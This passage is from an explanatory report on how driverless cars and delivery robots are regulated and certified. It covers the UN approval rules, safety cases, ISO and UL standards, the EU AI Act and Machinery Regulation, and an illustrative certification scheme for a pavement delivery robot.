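- how its developers built it, for example whether they control and record changes;
- how people use it, for example whether a tester has stayed within the speeds and weather for which the team has checked it.

The document covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers feed a recorded scene to the driving system and look at its output, which doesn't affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, the simulated cyclist behind it may have to swerve. Closed-loop tests are more informative about collisions but harder to get right, since the simulated cyclist has to react as a real one would.

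The ISO standard does not cover the validation of individual models, such as a model of one sensor, or the performance of the driving system itself. A maker could therefore use a fully qualified simulator to test the wrong situations, or get a credible result showing that its car is dangerous. Qualification supports the evidence for an approval under No. 185 but does not replace any of the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, wants later versions to cover the latest simulation methods.

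### Building a safety case

Consider an invented driverless shuttle that runs on a fixed route at up to 30 kilometres an hour and meets 400 people a day at zebra crossings. One part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stops for people at every crossing on its route |
| Argument | It detects them early enough, its brakes can stop it in the remaining distance, and it stops safely if a sensor fails |
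| Evidence | 600 staged crossings without a failure, brake measurements, and tests in which engineers disconnect sensors |
| Challenge | Are 600 crossings enough? Did anybody test the crossing that faces the low winter sun? |

The first challenge is that 600 successes are too few. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence only that the shuttle fails for fewer than 1 person in 200, which could still mean two failures a day among 400 people. Adding 100,000 simulated crossings without a failure lowers the limit to 3 in 100,000, or one failure in about 83 days. This is still too many, and the figure depends on the simulator being credible. The maker needs another kind of support, such as a laser scanner that can stop the shuttle without the neural network.

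The maker could answer the second challenge by testing in December or by taking the shuttle out of service for the hour when the sun is in the camera's view. A good challenge can lead the maker to change the vehicle or its operational design domain, as well as the document.

UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases of this kind. The safety organisation UL published the first edition in 2020, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard gives long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the number of emergency stops at crossings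 per 1,000 people. If that number doubles in November, the claim about detection needs review even if nobody has been hurt.

A maker can use UL 4600 to find gaps in its safety case before applying for approval, but the approval authority will assess the case against the UN requirements. Some US campaigners want more use of outside assessors. In its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), the Center for Auto Safety asks regulators to check whether competent, independent auditors have passed the applicant's safety case.

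The argument is harder to construct for newer driving systems. The shuttle's argument separates detection from braking, so an assessor can examine each separately. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. Japan pointed out in October 2026 that the workings of such a model are hard to inspect and its behaviour hard to reproduce, which complicates accident investigations. It proposed that the drafting group consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

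Some driving systems also accept instructions in plain language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends hazard analysis to these instructions and offers templates for the safety argument, with a worked example for a driving model called SimLingo. A passenger's instruction to hurry could be dangerous, so the safety case needs a claim about how the car handles unsafe requests.

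### Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities, and send them periodic reports. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-related data, which investigators must be able to read in a standard format. The manufacturer uses what it learns to revise its hazard analysis, and has to change the safety case when evidence from the road contradicts it.

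The January draft's reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires the vehicle to be towed. The Alliance thinks these are too broad, since they might cover a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy or a car that cannot drive because of slight damage to a sensor. It would prefer the thresholds US makers already use. Extra reports take time, but regulators can sort minor cases from serious ones, and they can't analyse cases they never receive. A threshold based only on injury and damage would also miss faults like the one that sent Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes without hurting anybody.

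The European Commission has studied measurements that could give earlier warnings. It tested how well simple indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. This makes the indicator useful for comparing fleets or software versions, but much less useful as an alarm, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would be false. Automated cars may also keep different distances from the vehicle ahead than human drivers do.

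UN vehicle regulations generally let an authority withdraw an approval if the vehicles no longer conform to it. Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds nonconforming vehicles approved elsewhere notifies the authority that granted the approval. If the fault is a serious danger, the country can stop the sale and use of the vehicles in its territory until the maker has corrected it.

This procedure was developed for faults such as a headlamp dimmer than the approved sample. A driving system can match its approved version exactly and still do something dangerous that nobody tested. An authority can then use the broad requirements to argue that a car which enters a closed lane breaks the duty to obey traffic rules, regardless of what the manufacturer predicted in the safety case. In the United States, where there is no approval to withdraw, NHTSA relies on recalls.

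### Documents, judgement and tests

The drafters acknowledge that they rely heavily on documents. In March 2026 Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the Forum that the texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Critics object to this approach for several reasons.

The Alliance argues that rules about process depend on the judgement of whoever applies them and don't guarantee a minimum level of safety, and that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft requires. As a lobby for carmakers, it has an interest in lighter assessment, and it opposes pre-sale approval in the United States. But its complaint about capacity deserves an answer, because a safety case can contain years of engineering work and an authority may have only a few people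 who can follow it.

The assessment rules also have gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom found that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An assessor could follow the assessment section and still miss a requirement stated elsewhere.

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University concludes that the EU's 2022 approval rules for automated driving never resolve the uncertainty during approval, and that the technology and the rules are instead adjusted repeatedly after the cars are on sale. In his view, this makes the public subjects of an experiment. His criticism applies to No. 185 too, because it also combines a limited operational design domain, tests of overall behaviour and monitoring in service.

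Another objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, which Nancy Leveson of MIT has long warned about. Someone who has to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

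The drafters' main reply is that no list of tests could be long enough. The European Commission gave the same reason for its earlier rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which says these systems are so complex that tests must be supplemented with the manufacturer's documentation. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the texts, stresses that the common framework replaces differing national approaches. He told Xinhua, in *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), that it breaks a ten-year deadlock. The drafters also expect to correct the rules and plan at least two rounds of amendments.

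Tests alone cannot prove a driverless car safe, but that is no reason to leave out a minimum test. A car that fails to stop for 1 pedestrian in 20 has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so even a modest fixed test would catch very bad systems, including those whose makers submit persuasive documents. Makers might tune their cars to a published test, but the authority could vary the pedestrian's clothing, the light and the speed each time. A minimum test would also make a country with few experts less dependent on the maker's own account.

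The rules' safeguards against confirmation bias are independent review and the authority's power to demand demonstrations and more tests. Both can work if the reviewer's job is to find faults, as in the search for "defeaters" under Assurance 2.0. A reviewer who only checks that every claim has some evidence would probably have approved the Nimrod safety case.

A guidance document is meant to help authorities by explaining the requirements without adding new ones. The Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If No. 185 takes effect in January as planned, the first applicants and assessors will work from a draft for about two months.

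### ISO standards and the UN rules

The Alliance's comments show how closely the January draft follows existing standards:

| Standard | Subject | Relation to the UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE PAS 22736 | Terms and levels for automated driving | The main definitions agree with it |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Definitions agree; overlaps with the safety management system |
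| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Overlaps with the safety management system |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Overlaps with the safety management system |
| ISO 31000 | Risk management | The risk management requirements are largely consistent with it |
| ISO 34503 | How to specify an operational design domain | Covers much of the same ground |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Virtual test environments | Offers a method for part of the evidence |

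A certificate for one of these standards doesn't automatically count as compliance with the regulation, even where the two overlap. The Alliance wants authorities to accept certificates where the subject matter is the same, which would save manufacturers from describing the same procedure twice in different terms. This is sensible for the organisation of safety work, but a certificate would not show whether a particular car drives as well as a competent and careful person, because none of these standards includes that comparison.

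None of the seven comes from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed bringing in SC 42's work through an "AI management system" aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The system would cover data, model development, testing and changes, alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need special tests for AI or a new approval each time a maker updates its model.

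Better records of data and changes would help any assessor. The second part of the proposal is riskier, because retraining can make the car worse at something it used to do well. An audit can confirm that the maker has a procedure for testing updates, but the authority should also see the test results before a major update reaches the road.

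## European law: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

EU product law rarely requires companies to follow a standard, but following one can make compliance easier to prove. The two most important laws for robots are the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which covers machines from circular saws to delivery robots and applies from 20 January 2027. Under the AI Act, only one standard so far has the legal effect of making compliance easier to prove, and it covers a company's procedures rather than its machines.

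### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have contained only broad "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the recognised European bodies: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications.
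2. Experts draft the standard. For AI they work in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies normally hold a final vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and against its own request.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
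5. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can show that it ran the tests in the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why the system still breaks the law. If there is no such standard, the provider has to defend its own choice of tests to every assessor.

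The company must obey the law in either case. The presumption is also limited to the provisions that the standard covers, which an annex lists clause by clause. If the European Parliament or a member state thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The Commission assessed an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and the overall aim of its management system differ from those in the Act.

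The Act defines risk as product safety engineers do, by the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 also allows the broader meaning from ISO 31000, which concerns an organisation's objectives. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, a company could have gained legal protection by using a management system built mainly around its own goals.

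ISO/IEC 23894 has the same problem because it follows ISO 31000. It is also only guidance, so it contains no requirements that a company could prove it meets. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, took a similar view of the international standards in a 2024 policy brief. It said harmonised standards should address risks to people instead of risks to organisations, and should set requirements for AI systems as well as for the companies that make them.

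The Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk either. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. But the judgement has to be about harm to people, and an authority can dispute it.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend reusing international clauses in European standards wherever possible, because companies that sell worldwide would otherwise have to maintain two sets of procedures. That is a good reason to copy the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on training or document control, but not its definition of risk.

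### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Commission's decision to cite it, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, took effect on 14 October. The standard is for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and supports Article 17 of the Act in particular (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

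Article 17 is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what a company must do. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act and written procedures for design, data management and risk management. It also needs procedures for testing before, during and after development, for monitoring its systems once they are on the market, and for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

A provider can adapt its procedures under Article 17 to the size of its organisation, but it can't drop a duty the Act imposes, although it could drop a control from ISO/IEC 42001. For example, 42001 largely lets the company decide whom to tell about an injury, whereas the Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it.

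EN 18286 gives providers a clear way to meet Article 17, but it makes much less difference to pedestrians who share a pavement with a robot, despite CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything". A company could follow the standard perfectly, testing its detector by a written procedure and having the right manager sign the report, even though the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50. The company would have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness.

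A standard would be more useful if it met the criteria in the checklist that the Commission uses to review drafts. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly meet the last criterion, because Article 17 itself is about the company. The standards still in preparation have a better chance of meeting it.

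### The remaining drafts

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the position on 10 July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Possible use for a delivery robot | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Finding and reducing the ways the robot could hurt people | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness, part 1, including logging | Reconstructing a collision | Public enquiry until 20 August |
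| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Evaluating the pedestrian detector | Enquiry finished; comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Preventing outsiders from taking over the robot | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Checking whether the detector misses some groups more often | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Checking the training images | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |

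European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October, reports that all of them were still in development that month. A second part of prEN 18229 is to cover accuracy and robustness. Together, that part and the draft on computer vision come closest to what an assessor of a pedestrian detector needs.

Even these two are unlikely to set performance thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can require tests and documents but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards supply the test methods and that "profiles" for each sector add the thresholds.

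This is probably the only workable arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's criterion about arbitrary choices. If a general standard defines how to measure the miss rate but lets each maker decide what rate is good enough, it leaves the most important choice open. Robots on pavements would need their own profile, and experts on machinery and road safety would be better placed to write it than a general AI committee.

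### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals cite delays in the standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The main rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

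More time makes sense if the standards are ready well before the new dates, because providers need to test their systems against them. If the standards are delayed again, providers would face the same problem in 2027. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. If it finds the finished standards inadequate, it will reconsider writing its own "common specifications", which would also give a presumption of conformity.

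The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, a term that helps determine which AI systems are high-risk. According to the recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that solely assists users, optimises performance or automates a task does not qualify.

The forklift's learned route planner shows a weakness in this approach. The planner exists to save time, so it has no safety function in this sense, yet a bad one could cause ten times as many collisions.

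### Cars, aircraft and machines

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, but the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules under the product law.

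Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start. An authority therefore approves a driverless car under vehicle law, which will include the UN regulation once it takes effect. Following EN 18286 gives a carmaker no presumption of conformity with those rules. The 2026 amendment changed little for aircraft. It inserted the duty to take the Act's requirements into account in seven more articles of the civil aviation law.

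The change was larger for machinery, because the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The stated reason is that the two laws might overlap. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the protection has been relocated rather than dropped. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy, quality management and incident reports, and provide a consistent level of protection. This wording is stronger than that for aircraft, where the Commission only has to take the requirements "into account".

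The Commission will determine whether the protection continues after the move. If its new rules are as late as the standards were, manufacturers will have only the Machinery Regulation's existing provisions to follow. Even if the rules are on time, there may be a gap of up to 18 months after the Regulation starts to apply.

Until harmonised standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, following those under the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity with the new AI requirements for machines. At present this could help a robot company only with quality management, because the only standard the Commission has cited is EN 18286, which covers that subject.

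### The Machinery Regulation

EU vehicle approval law covers motor vehicles designed to go faster than 25 kilometres an hour. A delivery robot that travels at walking pace is therefore machinery, as are an autonomous forklift and a humanoid in a warehouse.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and adds several requirements. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, guarded zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to receive information from it, stop it or move it to a safe position. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also provide for logs of safety software versions, which authorities can use to check conformity.

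A delivery robot cannot work behind a fence, so it needs devices that detect people. The Machinery Regulation does not specify how many people these devices may miss. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, and standards writers have not yet finished the requirements for learned detectors.

For most machines, the maker itself checks that the product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For Part A machines, the maker must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For Part B machines, the maker can do the assessment itself only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

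Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. Part B includes protective devices that detect people.

The maker of a product in Part A can choose the assessment procedure. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen of the product. In full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the maker's quality system for design, production and testing. Both involve a much closer examination of the engineering than an audit against 42001, but the maker still does most of the testing. So even when the law requires third-party assessment, an outsider may not have measured how often a detector misses people.

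### Does a frozen model evolve?

Most learned detectors stop learning before they go on sale. The company trains the network, fixes its parameters and installs the same copy in every machine. People disagree about whether such a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour", and the answer decides who may assess it:

| Design | If frozen models count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The forklift maker builds its own frozen detector to trigger the protective stop | Notified body | The maker |
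| A supplier sells the same frozen detector separately as a protective device | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
| The detector continues to learn during use | Notified body | Notified body |
| A learned planner has no safety function | The maker | The maker |

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen models. The term suggests change without help from an engineer, and a frozen model does not change on its own. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, which makes little sense for a model with fixed parameters. On this reading, a manufacturer's update is a new version that the manufacturer must assess, not an evolution of the old one.

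The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. The recitals justify outside assessment partly on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, and both are true of a frozen network. If the network fails to detect a worker in a grey poncho, the fault comes from its training, and freezing the network preserves that fault. The phrase "using machine learning approaches" can also refer to how the behaviour originally developed.

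The narrow reading would also leave Part A with very little to cover. For AI in a safety function, TR 5469 accepts learning only before use, so a careful manufacturer would not sell a protective stop that keeps learning during use. Third-party assessment would then apply mainly to designs that hardly anyone should build, and the common design, which finishes learning before use, would be exempt.

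The broad reading seems better for these reasons, although it would add cost and could create queues at notified bodies with few AI specialists. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Until it does, a maker that assesses its own frozen detector risks an authority later rejecting the assessment.

The dispute also affects the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law also requires a third-party assessment. If frozen models are not "self-evolving", the forklift maker's detector would need neither assessment by a notified body nor compliance with the new AI requirements for machinery.

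### Who can see the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works. It said a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose their clients. It also called for public access to minutes and working documents.

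The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest justified the disclosure of such standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since October, these should include EN 18286.

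It does not accept that this extends to drafts and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect before citation and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

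CEN and CENELEC say the process is already open at the right stage. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but anyone can comment on a finished draft in the public enquiry. They also say they have told the public more about the AI work than is customary, for example through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct requires participants who use information from outside the official minutes to keep one another's identity and affiliation confidential unless they have consent.

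This secrecy makes the claim about corporate dominance hard to check. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But an "independent" consultant may have AI companies as clients, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also warns that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude engineers who work for AI companies. This is a fair objection to such rules, but experts' employers could be published without excluding these engineers.

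The public enquiry has become a weaker safeguard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that in October 2025 the two organisations asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups can make final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry result is positive, the standard can be published without a final vote, and comments wait for the next version. EN 18286 still went through a final vote. For a later standard, if someone points out during the enquiry that a test leaves out wheelchair users, the test might not be corrected before publication.

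Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

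The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the Commission regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those two bodies. However, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Parliament and the member states could use it to require the publication of minutes and affiliations.

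## ISO/IEC 42007 applied: a certification scheme for a delivery robot

EU law will require delivery robots to detect people, but it doesn't specify how many people they may miss. A certification scheme could set that limit for one kind of machine. ISO/IEC 42007 is to be a guide for whoever sets up such a scheme, for example a regulator, a city, an industry association or a consumer group. It lists the decisions they have to make but doesn't set a safety threshold.

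### Status and contents of the guide

The American standards body ANSI proposed ISO/IEC 42007 in June 2024. According to the ISO/IEC proposal, companies were already getting certificates for their AI management, but no international guidance existed for schemes that certify the AI systems themselves. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, leads the work. A full draft came out in August 2026, and the German public enquiry on it closed on 3 November, according to ISO/IEC. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

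The August draft is on sale, and the working draft of June 2024 is free to read. Both have the same scope. ISO/IEC lists the newer draft at 24 pages, down from 38, but the committee may have cut little guidance, since ten of the old pages were bibliography and many others contained notes between drafters. SC 42 now shares responsibility for the text with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The details below come from the 2024 draft, and some may have changed.

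That draft was far from finished. Fifteen of its 24 clauses consisted only of notes, most of them plans to adapt ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to certification schemes. An annex listed 25 properties of AI systems, from accuracy to verifiability, in a table whose columns for descriptions, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards were all empty.

The finished clauses are more useful. Under them, the scheme owner should identify the AI system unambiguously, choose the properties to assess, select requirements for each, specify who may assess them and how, and decide what the certificate will state. The owner can also set different levels of assessment for different levels of risk. The guide sets no thresholds, such as a stopping distance, which is reasonable because it has to work for chatbots and medical software as well as robots. As a result, two schemes could both follow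 ISO/IEC 42007 even if one allowed a hundred times as many collisions as the other.

ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, a proposal for a new standard, says that 42007 does not define how to describe the system under assessment, so even the first decision may need another document. The new standard would require a minimum description that includes the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

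### The dispute over joint certification

The 2024 draft uses "joint certification" for a scheme that combines a product certificate with a management certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC records that some commenters support the combination, some find the label confusing, and some oppose any reliance on management requirements. Others object that ISO/IEC 42001 is too prominent in the draft, given the EU's AI Act, and that references to the standard make the guide less flexible.

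According to a further note, the product certifier in a joint scheme would examine the relevant management controls during the product assessment, and much more closely than in some existing schemes, where the certifier just accepts that the maker has a management certificate. For a delivery robot, the certifier might take the event log from a robot that had just made an emergency stop and check whether an investigator could reconstruct what happened.

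That is a good idea, but it doesn't require a certificate under 42001. The objection based on the AI Act has also become stronger since 2024, because the European Commission has rejected 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management rules and cited EN 18286 instead. A scheme could list the few controls on which its evidence depends, such as version records and incident investigations, and accept any competent audit that covers them. A special label may also be unnecessary, because the draft revision of the general guide to schemes, ISO/IEC's *Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025), has an annex on schemes that assess several types of object.

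*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) supports joint certification as part of a plan to make AI rules compatible across countries. Under the plan, one standard would lead to two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product, and governments would favour certified systems when buying. This could spare companies some duplicate audits. But ISO/IEC 42001, the paper's example of a management standard, contains no product requirements, so a robot's product certificate would need a second standard.

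*CEDAR-42001* (2026) takes the opposite approach and separates the two judgements. An auditor first decides whether the company meets an obligation in 42001. A separate diagnosis, based on the same evidence, then assesses how well the physical system is protected, without changing the first result. The paper applies this method retrospectively to the Cruise accident. Separate results are easier to interpret because good paperwork cannot offset a poorly protected system.

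### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that certificates should cover what an AI system does in use. They compare ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They give ISO/IEC 42001 their top rating for assurance and life-cycle coverage, but their lowest for impact and for giving the market a usable signal. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

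They set five requirements for a better scheme: it should produce comparable results, evaluate deployed systems and not just models, measure benefits as well as risks, be independent of the AI industry, and give buyers a signal they can use. Certificates would come in tiers, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit. One template is LEED, the rating system for green buildings, in which a building can earn points in several categories without a perfect score in any of them.

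A points system of this kind would be dangerous for a robot if low energy use could compensate for poor braking. A robot scheme needs a minimum that every machine must meet, with tiers only above it. Benefits are also hard to include, because the customer gets the parcel while a passer-by bears the risk.

The economic argument for certification fits delivery robots less well than other products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot identify the trustworthy systems and therefore won't pay extra for them. Their precedent is SOC 2, an audit standard for data security that spread because corporate customers demanded it. But most of the people a delivery robot might hit are not its customers, and a shop may accept a higher risk to pedestrians in exchange for a cheaper robot. A certificate would protect pedestrians much better if the city required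 it for a permit.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as an addition to regulation, and point to a Connecticut law of June 2026. The law creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

### A trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research organisation Fraunhofer has published a catalogue for assessing AI applications, which works like a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tests the catalogue on a neural network that recognises emotions in faces, taken from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression.

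The team first rebuilt the original network, which classified about 54% of faces correctly. Technical tests then showed that the network's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. This problem had not been apparent from the documents. The team enlarged the network, improved the training data and added information about age, gender and race. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The team concluded that the new version satisfied the catalogue on reliability and fairness, the two subjects they had assessed.

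The catalogue clearly helped Autischer and colleagues build a better system, but the certificate is less convincing. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 or older and 54.89% for blurred images, both below the minimum set for average accuracy. They accepted the first result because they couldn't find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience, but said other uses would require a solution before certification. This is a fair decision for an art installation. But older people are among those a delivery robot could hurt most on a pavement, so a scheme for such robots needs requirements for separate groups as well as an average.

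The team also assessed its own system, so in ISO/IEC terms the result is a declaration, not a certification. An outside assessor might have been less willing to accept the gap.

### The robot and its operating conditions

The following scheme is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The scheme owner is an association of cities. The applicant is our robot company, whose 200 robots cover 40,000 kilometres a month.

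The certificate applies to:

- one hardware model and revision, including its cameras, laser scanner, brakes and tyres, with up to 10 kilograms of parcels;
- software version 4.2, including the map and the exact parameters of the pedestrian detector;
- the remote supervision centre, with at least one supervisor for every ten robots;
- operation on the pavements and marked crossings of one mapped district, in daylight, above freezing, at up to 1.5 metres a second.

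The certifier also records a cryptographic hash of the software, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. An inspector can later read the hash from a robot on the street and check whether the robot is running the certified version.

The 2024 draft would also allow a scheme to certify one component, such as the detector. A supplier could then sell the detector to several robot makers without repeating every test. But whether a robot stops in time also depends on its brakes, weight and speed, so this scheme certifies the whole machine.

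### Which properties to assess

The drafters expect most schemes to use only a few of the 25 properties, since a scheme that covered all of them would take too long to apply. They also want to drop any property that nobody can turn into a requirement an assessor can check.

Our scheme uses seven of the listed characteristics: safety, bias and fairness, robustness, reliability, controllability, security and traceability. It leaves out truthfulness and portability, which hardly matter to a pedestrian. It also leaves out "trustworthiness", because the list already includes many of the characteristics that make it up, and it would add nothing an assessor could measure. Privacy matters because the robots film everyone they pass, but the scheme leaves it to data protection authorities, who already deal with it. The certificate therefore has to state that it doesn't cover privacy.

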